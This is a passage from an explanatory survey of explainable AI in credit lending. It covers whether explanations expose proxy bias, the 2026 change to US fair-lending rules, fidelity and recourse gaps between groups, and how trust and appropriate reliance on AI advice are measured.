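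The occupation example suggests that explanations should help people notice direct discrimination but not discrimination through a proxy. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024) and found the same pattern. Participants were better able to recognise the unfairness of proxy bias when told how the proxy was related to the protected attribute, a fact about the applicants that no explanation of the model contained.

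The more recent *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations designed to show bias, with pictures of how much there was and in which direction. Participants made parole decisions with AI advice, and the explanations made their decisions fairer. But the researchers had no access to the COMPAS model, so they generated the explanations with random numbers and balanced them across the different kinds of advice. The experiment therefore shows that people respond when a display tells them about bias, but not that a real explanation method would have found any.

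Explanations can also lead people to trust an unfair model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) assigned online participants to one of three conditions. The conditions differed in how much the explanation included material that might raise trust without showing whether the model was fair. In one condition, the researchers added statistics about the model's accuracy to the basic explanation. They also read participants' written answers to see who had noticed discrimination by race or sex. As the title reports, the extra material led people to support a highly discriminatory model without good reason. Even a correct accuracy figure doesn't show how the errors are distributed across groups, as the COMPAS table illustrates.

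Small differences in how an explanation is presented can affect how well people spot bias. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) includes a small study in which people looked for bias in models that detect hate speech. Some saw how strongly each word counted and whether it pushed the model towards or away from its answer. Others saw only the strength. People spotted bias better without the direction, although both versions highlighted the same words equally strongly. One possible reason is that a reader checking for bias mainly needs to see that a word such as "Muslim" or "gay" mattered at all, and the direction is a distraction.

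*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that the better people understood visual explanations of biased models, the less they trusted those models. That is encouraging, since distrust was the right response. But it also means a company that chooses explanations by how much users trust the product could end up with the ones that make bias hardest to notice.

These experiments differ too much in their tasks and displays to yield a general success rate. They suggest that an auditor should show people group statistics as well as explanations, because the statistics contain information about proxies that the explanations lack.

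### What American lending law tests now

Until 2026, a US lender using the occupation model would have faced a legal question under the *effects test*, also called disparate impact. Under this test, a neutral-looking practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend this. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that a practice with less unequal effects could not reasonably meet as well. The 30-point gap would have been the initial evidence against the occupation model, and evidence about repayment and alternative models might have decided the case.

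The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Neutral criteria are still illegal if they work as proxies that a lender designed or applied to favour or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic. The bank therefore still breaks the law if it picked its occupations to exclude women, but under the CFPB's reading, the gap alone is no longer a violation if the bank picked them because they predict repayment.

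Explanations are poorly suited to this new question. SHAP can show that the model relies on occupation, but not why the bank chose to include it. Emails and design documents are more likely to contain that evidence. Direct use of a protected attribute is easier to judge, because the official commentary bars a statistical credit scoring system from using any prohibited characteristic except age, which must not count against elderly applicants. SHAP should therefore attribute nothing to sex or race in a lawful American credit model, which is another reason why finding a zero there proves so little.

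Opponents of the change told the CFPB that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The Bureau answered that deliberate proxies are still covered, and that liability for effects could burden developers and hold back models that expand access to credit. It added that the wording of the Act settles the matter in any case. It declined to say whether statistical gaps alone could establish intentional discrimination, leaving that to the courts. Lenders asked it to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' demographics to check their own compliance, but it declined to add that to the rule.

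In practice, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has stopped looking at the effects of credit decisions. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the Bureau told Congress in spring 2026 that it now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

The courts may still restore the test. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers effects. The Bureau acknowledges that two federal appeals courts have found that it does, but considers their reasoning thin. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the changes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such suit.

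Many lenders still have to measure gaps between groups. The Fair Housing Act, a separate law, covers home loans, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows claims based on effects. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the change will probably matter most for credit cards, personal loans, car finance and some business lending. Some states also have effects tests. New Jersey recently adopted one, and according to Romero's *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026), the association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices. If a bank used the occupation model for both mortgages and credit cards, a federal claim about the mortgages could be based on the model's effects, but under the Bureau's rule, one about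 the credit cards would require showing intent.

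## Do explanations serve all groups equally well?

*Explanation fairness* means that explanations are equally good across groups. A bank can treat two applicants alike and still give one of them a worse explanation. Suppose its network refuses credit to a man and a woman, both because of their debts. The bank gives the man that reason but tells the woman it was her short time in her current job, which hardly affected her score. She therefore doesn't reduce her debts, and the bank refuses her again. Measures of group fairness would not detect this because they compare only the decisions.

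### Fidelity gaps

For surrogate models, the obvious thing to compare is fidelity, or how often the surrogate agrees with the model. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define two gaps:

gap from average = overall fidelity − fidelity in the worst-served group

gap between groups = average of |fidelity in group j − fidelity in group k| over all pairs of groups

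Suppose a decision tree imitates the bank's network for 1,000 applicants. It agrees with the network for 95% of the 900 applicants in one group and 75% of the 100 in the other. Overall fidelity is a high 93%, but the gap from average, measured for the worst-served group, is 18 percentage points, and the gap between groups is 20. If the larger group had the 75% and the smaller one the 95%, overall fidelity would be 77%. The gap between groups would still be 20 points, but the gap from average would be only 2, because the worst-served group would make up 90% of the applicants and so largely determine the average.

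The direction of the errors matters too. Suppose the network approves 80% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller. If all 25 of the tree's errors in the smaller group are approvals of people the network refuses, the tree approves 75% of that group. If its errors in the larger group roughly cancel out, an auditor who sees only the tree will find a gap in approval rates of about 5 points instead of 30. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that, in general, the surrogate's gap in approval rates differs from the model's by exactly the difference between the two groups' average errors, where errors in opposite directions cancel.

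They measured fidelity gaps on four datasets covering income (48,842 people), bar exam results (20,427), deaths in intensive care (21,139) and reoffending (6,150). They compared men with women on the income and intensive care data, five racial groups on the bar exam data and two on the reoffending data. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each dataset, without using the protected attribute. The table shows the gaps for the neural networks in percentage points.

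| Dataset | LIME, from average | LIME, between groups | GAM, between groups | Small tree, between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6.9 | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Bar exam | 21.4 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Intensive care | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

On the income data, LIME's gap between groups is three times its gap from average, which implies that the group with worse explanations made up about two thirds of the sample. That group is men, so the worse-served group need not be a minority. The gap between groups falls from 20.6 points to 3.0 when agreement is measured by AUC instead of the share of matching decisions. LIME probably ranked people in nearly the right order in both groups but put many more men on the wrong side of the 50% cut-off.

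SHAP had no gap because its values are defined to add up to the model's output. They would add up even if SHAP divided the credit among features badly. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to a few features, as a bank writing to applicants probably would.

Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated an admissions officer who uses the bar exam model. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences between men and women in how often the officer decided correctly. But the simulation based the officer's response to good and bad explanations on earlier studies of a different task, so it shows only that fidelity gaps could have this effect.

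### Stability, consistency and length

Explanations can also differ between groups in ways other than fidelity. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) compared explanations for men and women in data on German loans and Portuguese school pupils, and for racial groups in the COMPAS data. It tested six attribution methods on a logistic regression and a neural network for each dataset.

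| Quality | Measure | Significant differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (logistic regression only) | Overlap between the explanation's top five features and the model's five largest weights | 2 of 18 |
| Faithfulness | Change in the output after adding noise to all but the top five features | 11 of 36 |
| Stability | Change in the explanation after adding noise to the input | 5 of 36 |
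| Consistency | Change in the explanation when the method runs again on the same input | 1 of 36 |
| Sparsity | Number of features with an attribution above a threshold | 11 of 36 |

Overall, 30 of 162 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce about eight. The excess is less certain than it looks, because each comparison uses five random splits of the same data and the same people recur across the splits.

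Integrated Gradients differed between groups most often, in a third of its comparisons, followed by SHAP at 30%. SHAP has a zero fidelity gap because its full set of numbers always adds up to the output, but its top five features can still leave out more of what matters for one group than for the other. In half of the cases where a method's explanations of a model were unequal, only one measure detected the difference, so an auditor who checks a single measure could easily miss it.

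Differences in sparsity are not necessarily unfair. If the bank's network relies mainly on long credit histories for older applicants and on a dozen weaker signals for younger ones, a faithful explanation will be longer for a younger applicant. Dai and colleagues warn that forcing both explanations to the same length could make one of them less faithful.

### What causes the gaps?

Balagopalan and colleagues trained small trees as surrogates on equal numbers from each group, but this did little to reduce the gaps between groups on most datasets. They had more success retraining LIME's surrogates with extra weight on the examples the first attempt got wrong. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, though gaps of 1 to 2 points often remained.

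In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) offer a reason why balancing might help less than expected. They generated artificial data in which they controlled one possible cause of fidelity gaps at a time, trained models on it and measured the gaps for LIME. The table describes each cause in lending terms and gives the largest gap between groups that it produced, which in every case occurred with a neural network.

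| Cause | Example | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample | Only 5% of past applicants are women | 1.6 |
| Omitted variable | The data leave out something that affects repayment | 1.6 |
| Covariate shift | The data include no women on low incomes, but such women now apply | 4.5 |
| Concept shift | Debt predicts default differently for women and men | 27.6 |

Balancing the groups addresses the first cause, which mattered least. If low-income women are missing from the bank's records, adding records of high-income women will not help.

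Under concept shift, the gap was 27.6 points when the network had no access to the protected attribute and 5.9 points when it did. A network that has to infer a person's group from other features probably learns a more complicated function, which LIME's weighted sum fits badly. This would be a problem for American lenders, whose credit scoring systems are not allowed to consider sex. With logistic regression the gap stayed below 0.6 points, but the model's accuracy became more unequal between groups as the shift grew, so LIME's explanations were faithful to a model that served one group badly.

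On real data, two results from the income dataset ran opposite to the simulations. Giving the network access to sex raised the gap from 6.7 to 7.8 points, and removing nationality lowered it from 8.3 to 7.0. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes its findings on concept shift and omitted variables as consistent. Mhasawade and colleagues tested only LIME. Their work gives good reason to investigate the data and the model before adjusting the explanation method, but a bank couldn't yet use it to decide which adjustment to make.

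### Unequal routes to approval

An explanation can be equally accurate for everyone and much more useful to some. *Recourse* is a person's ability to reverse a decision by changing their circumstances. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, measure it by the distance from a refused applicant to the nearest point at which the model would approve them:

recourse gap = |average distance in group 1 − average distance in group 2|, counting only refused applicants

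Suppose the scorecard approves applicants at 33 points, and refused applicants average 28 points in group 1 and 18 in group 2. To be approved, a typical refused applicant in group 1 needs £5,000 more income or less debt, while one in group 2 needs £15,000. The recourse gap is 10 points, or £10,000, even if the bank approves the same share of each group.

Distance is a rough guide to effort, since an extra £5,000 is harder to find on a low wage. Gupta and colleagues allow for this by setting the effort of changing each feature separately. An average can also hide people who have no realistic route to approval. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (2023) therefore includes a definition of fairness that requires the same share of each group to be able to reach approval within a fixed amount of effort. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) describes an individual version,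 which requires that a person would have needed the same effort had they belonged to another group. Like counterfactual fairness, this version needs assumptions about what else would have been different.

Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, generated 3,357 counterfactual explanations across five datasets on credit and income. They count only differences that hurt the disadvantaged group:

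burden = max(0, average effort in the disadvantaged group − average effort in the advantaged group)

How far people had to move depended significantly on the method used to search for counterfactuals. The simplest method, What-If, finds the most similar person in the data whom the model approves and uses that person as the target for a refused applicant. This put significantly more of the burden on disadvantaged groups. MOC, which evolves many candidate changes and doesn't depend on finding a similar person, brought the burden close to zero. With What-If, a woman might therefore get more demanding advice than a man only because the data contain few approved women like her, even though a smaller change would have been enough.

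Making the decisions fairer did not reliably make recourse fairer. Reweighting training examples to balance outcomes across groups increased the recourse burden, while duplicating or discarding examples near the decision boundary tended to improve the fairness of both decisions and recourse. These burdens may be overstated because the formula turns every negative difference into zero, so chance differences between groups can add to the average burden but never cancel out.

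A bank could also train the model to equalise recourse, as Gupta and colleagues propose. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) simulated repeated retraining with their method. At the start, applicants had to raise one feature to get a good outcome. After fifteen steps, the decision boundary had moved so far that they had to lower both features, so anyone who had followed the original advice would have moved in the wrong direction.

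### Letters from language models

If the bank asks a language model to turn SHAP values into a letter, the letter can also serve some groups better than others. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested this with data on German loans, Saudi employees, Portuguese pupils and American law students. They took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction from each dataset, and five language models wrote each person an explanation from their profile and their three most important SHAP values. The predictive models had not used protected attributes such as sex, race or age, and the prompt stated this.

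Each language model wrote explanations under three conditions: with the person's protected attributes disclosed, with them withheld, and with one of them swapped (for example, a woman's profile said "male"). Five comparisons then separate the possible causes of a difference in the explanations.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Two groups, attributes disclosed | The total difference |
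| Two groups, attributes withheld | The effect of the groups' other features |
| One group, disclosed against withheld | The effect of disclosure |
| One person, true against swapped attribute | The effect of the attribute's value |
| People from different groups shown with the same attribute | The effect of other features when an attribute is visible |

Most false statements were about the other features. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini presented it as a reason against them in 37 of 39 cases, apparently on the assumption that more experience is better. The mistake did not depend on the employee's sex, but it affected a larger share of women because 53% of them had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of men. As a result, 70% of men but only 37% of women received a letter that was right about whether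 the most important feature counted for or against them.

Using a more faithful language model remedied these errors. None of the 19 significant differences in faithfulness involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, the two most expensive models in the study. Withholding the protected attributes didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. GPT-4o-mini stated 96% of feature values correctly for Saudi women when given their sex, age and health, but only 84% without them.

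Differences in coverage and tone came mainly from the protected attributes themselves and appeared in the best models too. In 38% of its letters to non-white law applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%. The letters were limited to 250 words, so the disclaimer left less room for the explanation. Letters to non-white applicants covered 15% of the features outside the top three when race was disclosed and 28% when it was withheld.

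The researchers scored each letter's tone from −1 to 1 by counting positive and negative words. GPT-4.1's letters to pupils averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys. Relabelling the girls as boys lowered their average to 0.36. It is unclear whether a pupil would notice a difference that small.

Withholding the protected attributes removed most of these differences in coverage and tone. Only the two most faithful models showed no significant differences between groups when the attributes were withheld, and with 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed small differences. Some of the remaining differences may be legitimate. For example, women's letters mentioned undergraduate grades more often partly because more of the women had good grades.

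### How different would two letters be anyway?

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, May 2026) makes a much larger claim. Veldanda gave five language models 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic details, usually signalled by a name, and the model had to explain a decision that the prompt had already fixed. Veldanda compared the resulting 400 pairs of explanations on eight measures, including length, tone and reading difficulty, and reported highly significant disparities on all eight.

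The test was almost certain to find a difference. For each pair, Veldanda took the absolute difference in length, such as |110 words − 122 words| = 12, and tested whether these differences were typically above zero. An absolute difference can't be negative, and two separately written texts almost never have exactly the same length. Letters about two men, James and Robert, would also differ by a few words.

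The reported effect sizes, which divide the average difference by its standard deviation, have the same problem. They range from 0.46 to 0.86, conventionally considered small to large. But this effect size would be about 1.3 if a measure were normally distributed across texts and the person's group had no effect on it.

Balagopalan and colleagues' significance tests have a similar weakness. They test whether the absolute gaps between groups over five runs are above zero, but absolute gaps can't be negative, so any five nonzero gaps give a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03, however small they are. LIME's 20.6-point gap is too large and too consistent across runs to dismiss, but some of the gaps of 1 or 2 points may be due to chance.

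One solution is a baseline that compares letters about people with different names from the same group. If letters about a man and a woman differ by 30 words on average, and letters about two men or two women differ by 28, then sex is needed to explain only about 2 words of the difference. Running the same prompt twice would be a poor baseline here, because Veldanda used a setting that makes a model nearly repeat itself.

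The other solution is to keep the plus and minus signs. If half of the women's letters are 20 words longer than the men's and half are 20 words shorter, the absolute difference averages 20 but the signed difference averages zero. Veldanda does report signed results for five measures and five kinds of comparison, and only four of these 25 results are significant at the 5% level:

- Explanations about women were 17 words longer than those about men and gave 1.25 more distinct reasons.
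- Explanations about Muslims gave 1.55 fewer distinct reasons than those about Christians and were harder to read by about half a school grade.

About one result in 25 would reach that level by chance. The findings on religion also rest on only eight scenarios, so a larger study is needed to establish whether the pattern is real. No signed differences by race or age were significant, nor were any differences in tone.

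Veldanda also instructed two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone or reading difficulty. Veldanda suggests that these inequalities are built into the models during training. But the instructions would also have failed if most of the differences were ordinary variation between texts, which a request for fairness would not be expected to reduce.

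## How is trust measured?

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, and reliance by recording what people do with a system's advice. Neither measure alone shows whether people are right to trust the system or follow its advice.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust* is an attitude. Most studies of AI use a definition that Lee and See proposed in 2004 for automated machinery, in which trusting a system means expecting it to help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the system and depends on factors such as whether it is competent and serves the user's interests. *Reliance* is behaviour, which here means following the system's advice.

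Suppose the bank's software now advises a loan officer, who makes the final decision. The officer might distrust the software but follow it anyway because managers question every decision that goes against its advice. Or the officer might trust it in general but overrule it on one application because someone has obviously mistyped the income. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, similarly point out that a customer may not trust a bank adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option.

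Trust is *calibrated* if it matches the system's trustworthiness. A higher trust score is therefore an improvement only if the system deserves more trust than it was getting. If the bank replaced software that was right 90% of the time with software that was right 60% of the time, the officer's trust should fall, and an explanation that kept it high would do harm. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) argues that people should actively distrust an untrustworthy system. It cites an estimate that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure distrust.

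Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI. People who trusted the AI more were slightly more likely to accept its correction when they had been wrong, but also slightly more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong.

### Questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed the most common questionnaire in 2000 for automated systems. People rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven are favourable (for example, that the system is reliable or that the person feels confident in it) and five are unfavourable (for example, that the system is deceptive). Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the scores for the unfavourable statements and average all 12.

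Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then rate the systems. The ratings did not fit a single scale, and fitted acceptably only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as separate factors.

Scoring trust and distrust together or separately affects the results. Suppose one officer thinks the software is very capable but suspects that it works against applicants, and gives every statement a 6. A second officer has no strong views and gives every statement a 4. With a single score, the first officer gets 4.3 and the second gets 4.0, so they look similar. With separate scores, the first gets 6 for both trust and distrust, and the second gets 4 for both.

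But someone who gives every statement a 6 may just tend to agree with statements. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) also found two factors, and notes that they could be a side effect of wording some statements negatively. Adding negative statements about reliability, such as "the system is unreliable", would help test this. If the answers to them grouped with those about deception rather than those about reliability, the wording would probably be responsible. The study still recommends the full questionnaire as a measure of trust, partly because answers to the 12 statements were highly consistent with one another. That consistency doesn't show that the statements measure a single attitude, since two closely related attitudes could also produce it.

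In 2018, Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and Litman published a set of scales for explainable AI. Their trust scale has eight statements, and only one, about being wary of the tool, is unfavourable. Another is that the tool is so reliable that the person can count on it to be correct all the time. Nobody should agree with that about software that is right 90% of the time, so a perfect score for such software would indicate too much trust. A separate scale measures satisfaction with an explanation, and includes a statement that the explanation helps the person judge when to trust the tool. People who agree feel able to make this judgment, but they may be wrong.

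Twelve statements are too many for a researcher who wants to measure trust after every few decisions, so *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* tested a version with three: the person is confident in the AI, the AI is reliable, and the person can trust it. The researchers chose these because they were among the statements that best predicted the total score and people's intention to use the system. In two studies with about 180 people each, half of the participants answered the short version. They gave higher trust scores to systems described as competent or honest than to systems described as incompetent or dishonest.

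The short version has weaknesses. All three statements are favourable, so it cannot measure distrust separately or detect people who agree with everything. The participants read descriptions of AI systems instead of using one. The researchers checked whether trust predicted intentions, using statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation", but someone who has just said they can trust a system will probably agree with that too, whatever they would do in practice.

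Questionnaire answers predict behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on an AI correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice. Stated willingness therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice, which makes a questionnaire a poor substitute for recording what they do. People who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on it less.

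### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measures of reliance compare people's decisions with the advice:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the advice / all decisions

switch rate = decisions changed to match the advice / decisions that first differed from it

For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

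Suppose the officer first puts an applicant's risk of default at 40%, the software estimates 60%, and the officer settles on 55%. The officer has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.75. The weight is 0 if the officer ignores the advice and 1 if the officer adopts it completely. It is undefined if the officer's first estimate matches the advice.

None of these measures shows whether reliance was appropriate, because none of the formulas includes the right answer. If 60% of such applicants default, the officer should have moved further toward the advice, and if 40% do, the officer should not have moved at all, but the weight of advice is 0.75 in both cases. Another problem with the agreement rate is that it counts decisions the officer would have made without advice.

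### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues' solution is to record a first decision, show the advice, record a second decision and compare both with the right answer. They then calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice / all wrong first decisions followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept after wrong advice / all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

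Unless researchers record a person's decision before showing them the AI's advice, they cannot tell whether someone who followed wrong advice was misled by it or would have made the same mistake alone.

Suppose the officer decides 100 applications, the software is right on 70 of them, and the officer never changes a decision that the software agrees with. The table shows how many the officer gets right in the end with advice alone and with advice and an explanation.

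| Officer's first decision | Advice | Cases | Right in the end, advice alone | Right in the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 | 36 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | | **100** | **68** | **70** |

With advice alone, relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40. The explanation raises relative AI reliance to 0.90 but halves relative self-reliance to 0.20. It also raises accuracy from 68% to 70%, the agreement rate from 82% to 92% and the switch rate from 70% to 87%. A researcher who looked only at the last three measures might conclude that the explanation had worked.

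However, the officer became worse at telling good advice from bad. With advice alone, the officer switched in 75% of disagreements where the software was right and 60% where it was wrong, a difference of 15 percentage points. With the explanation, these figures were 90% and 80%, a difference of 10 points. Accuracy rose because the officer followed the software more often, and the software was right in two thirds of their disagreements.

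The officer also adds nothing to the software, which would have been right in 70% of cases by itself. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. To improve on the software, the officer must gain more right answers by rejecting bad advice than they lose by rejecting good advice. The officer gains 8 and loses 10 with advice alone, and gains 4 and loses 4 with the explanation.

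*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but there was no evidence that people had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

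The two ratios have their own limitations. Asking people for a first decision changes the task, because they may be less willing to switch once they have committed to an answer. The ratios also leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree at first. In this example, that is 40 of the 100 cases, including 10 in which the officer and the software were both wrong.

Relative self-reliance is also hard to measure for an accurate system because it makes few errors for people to resist. An officer who decides 20 applications with software that is right 95% of the time will see about one piece of wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues got enough errors to study by choosing reviews so that their AI was wrong on half of them, although it was normally right 86% of the time. However, people might behave differently with an AI that is rarely wrong.

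### Three definitions of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective data, and found three competing views of what it means:

- The *traditional* view, in ten studies, looks only at the final decision. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.
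- The *appropriateness* view, in another ten, is that of Schemmer and colleagues. It counts only cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed.
- The *dominance* view, in two, asks whether the AI's influence made the person's decisions better or worse.

These differences can produce very different figures from the same data. With advice alone, the officer in the example ends up agreeing with the software in 22 of the 30 cases where it is wrong, so over-reliance is 73% on the traditional view. The appropriateness view excludes the ten cases where the officer had already made the same mistake, so over-reliance is 12 of 20, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis also give a formula that divides those 12 cases by all 60 initial disagreements, giving 20%. A study that reports "over-reliance" without its formula is therefore almost impossible to compare with another.

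It's also unclear how far the results apply to professionals. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI. Some of the tasks, such as identifying birds or finding a way through a maze, are very different from deciding on a loan. Raees and Papangelis also note that most research covers tasks with one right answer, where the user accepts or rejects the advice. It's much less clear how to measure appropriate reliance on a language model that drafts a report, when the user may keep some paragraphs and rewrite others.

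Many of the studies also asked participants about trust or confidence. Raees and Papangelis conclude that these answers don't necessarily show whether people can rely on AI appropriately, since someone may report high trust in a system only because it agrees with them.

### Comparing people with the best possible decision

A perfect score on both of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios may be impossible. The officer in the example would have to be right in all 90 of the 100 cases where either the officer or the software was right at first. If nothing on the screen distinguishes the software's mistakes from its correct advice, nobody could do that, and the best policy would be to follow the software every time and get 70 right.

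*Decision-theoretic* measures take this into account by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Suppose the screen also shows the software's confidence, and the 60 initial disagreements divide like this:

| Software's confidence | Disagreements | Software right | Officer right at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Low | 30 | 13 | 17 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the software when its confidence is high and keeps the officer's first decision when that confidence is low. They get 27 + 17 = 44 of the disagreements right, plus the 30 cases in which both were right, for an accuracy of 74%. If the officer's accuracy is still 68%, the shortfall is 6 percentage points, rather than the 22 points found by comparing it with perfection.

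The same comparison can separate the accuracy lost by following the software too often from the accuracy lost by following it in the wrong cases. The officer followed the software in 42 of the 60 disagreements, while the ideal decision-maker followed it in 30. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow it 42 times would choose all 30 high-confidence cases and 12 of the others, and would average 72.4% accuracy. About 1.6 points of the shortfall therefore come from following the software too often, and the other 4.4 from following it in the wrong cases. The bank might reduce the first loss by telling officers how often the software is wrong. Officers would need to make better use of the confidence display to reduce the second.

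This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a default costs the bank five times as much as refusing a good borrower, the ideal decision-maker would be more cautious about approving loans. The researcher therefore has to decide how much each outcome is worth before scoring anyone.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that such measures work only when someone has already defined the decision. They discuss a 2024 framework by Guo and colleagues that assumes known values for the outcomes, ideal updating of beliefs and an optimal benchmark. In their example, a hiker asks an AI which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly identifies the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The hiker relied on correct advice, but might have done better to wait, turn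 back or ask someone with more experience.

These measures need a right answer, as do relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which is a good reason not to use any of them for every decision. They all seem to suit the decision to approve or refuse a standard loan reasonably well, at least when the bank can find out who repays. They would be less useful if the loan officer really had to decide whether the applicant needed a loan at all.

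### Can a language model rate trust calibration?

Experiments with people are expensive, so some researchers ask language models to judge explanations instead. *XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP and LIME, on eight qualities, each from 1 to 7. GPT-5.4 gave ratings in the roles of machine learning developer, data scientist, manager and end user. One quality was trust calibration, defined in the prompt as how well the explanation helped the reader adjust their trust in the model appropriately, "not too much or too little".

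To check the model's ratings, the researchers asked 48 people to rate explanations of one prediction task, whether a telephone customer would leave. The model's average ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with the human averages. This evidence is limited because it comes from only four explanations, each with eight averages. Much of the correlation could come from differences between the qualities. If people and the model both gave every explanation a high score for clarity and a low one for transparency, their ratings would correlate well even if they ranked the explanations differently.

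The correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings was 0.20 for trust calibration and −0.89 for actionability, or how much an explanation helps someone take the right next step. On actionability, the model therefore tended to prefer the explanations that people liked least. Neither figure is reliable, because there were only four explanations, and Fleischhauer and colleagues describe both as exploratory. In a larger comparison without human raters, ratings from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had a correlation of 0.80 for simplicity but only 0.42 for trust calibration.

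GPT-5.4 rated permutation importance highest for trust calibration. This method measures how much a model's accuracy falls when someone shuffles one feature's values across the dataset, and it produces one list of important features for the whole model. This list might affect how much an officer trusts the software in general, but it can't help the officer tell which of two recommendations is wrong, because the list is the same for both.

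A rater who sees only an explanation can at most predict its effect on trust calibration. Measuring the effect requires knowing how trustworthy the system is and how people's trust or reliance changes when they see the explanation. *XAI-Arena* asked its 48 participants to judge how well each explanation would help them but did not observe them using it, so their ratings are also predictions. Agreement between the model and these participants could mean that both make the same mistake. In Hase and Bansal's study, people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

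A better test of a language model as a rater would use explanations that researchers had already tested in experiments like Schemmer and colleagues'. Without seeing the results, the model would predict how much each explanation changed relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. If its predictions were accurate for new explanations and new tasks, researchers could use it to choose which explanations to test with people. Fleischhauer and colleagues also see their method as a way to screen explanations, and say it should not replace human evaluation.

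## Do explanations help people rely on AI correctly?

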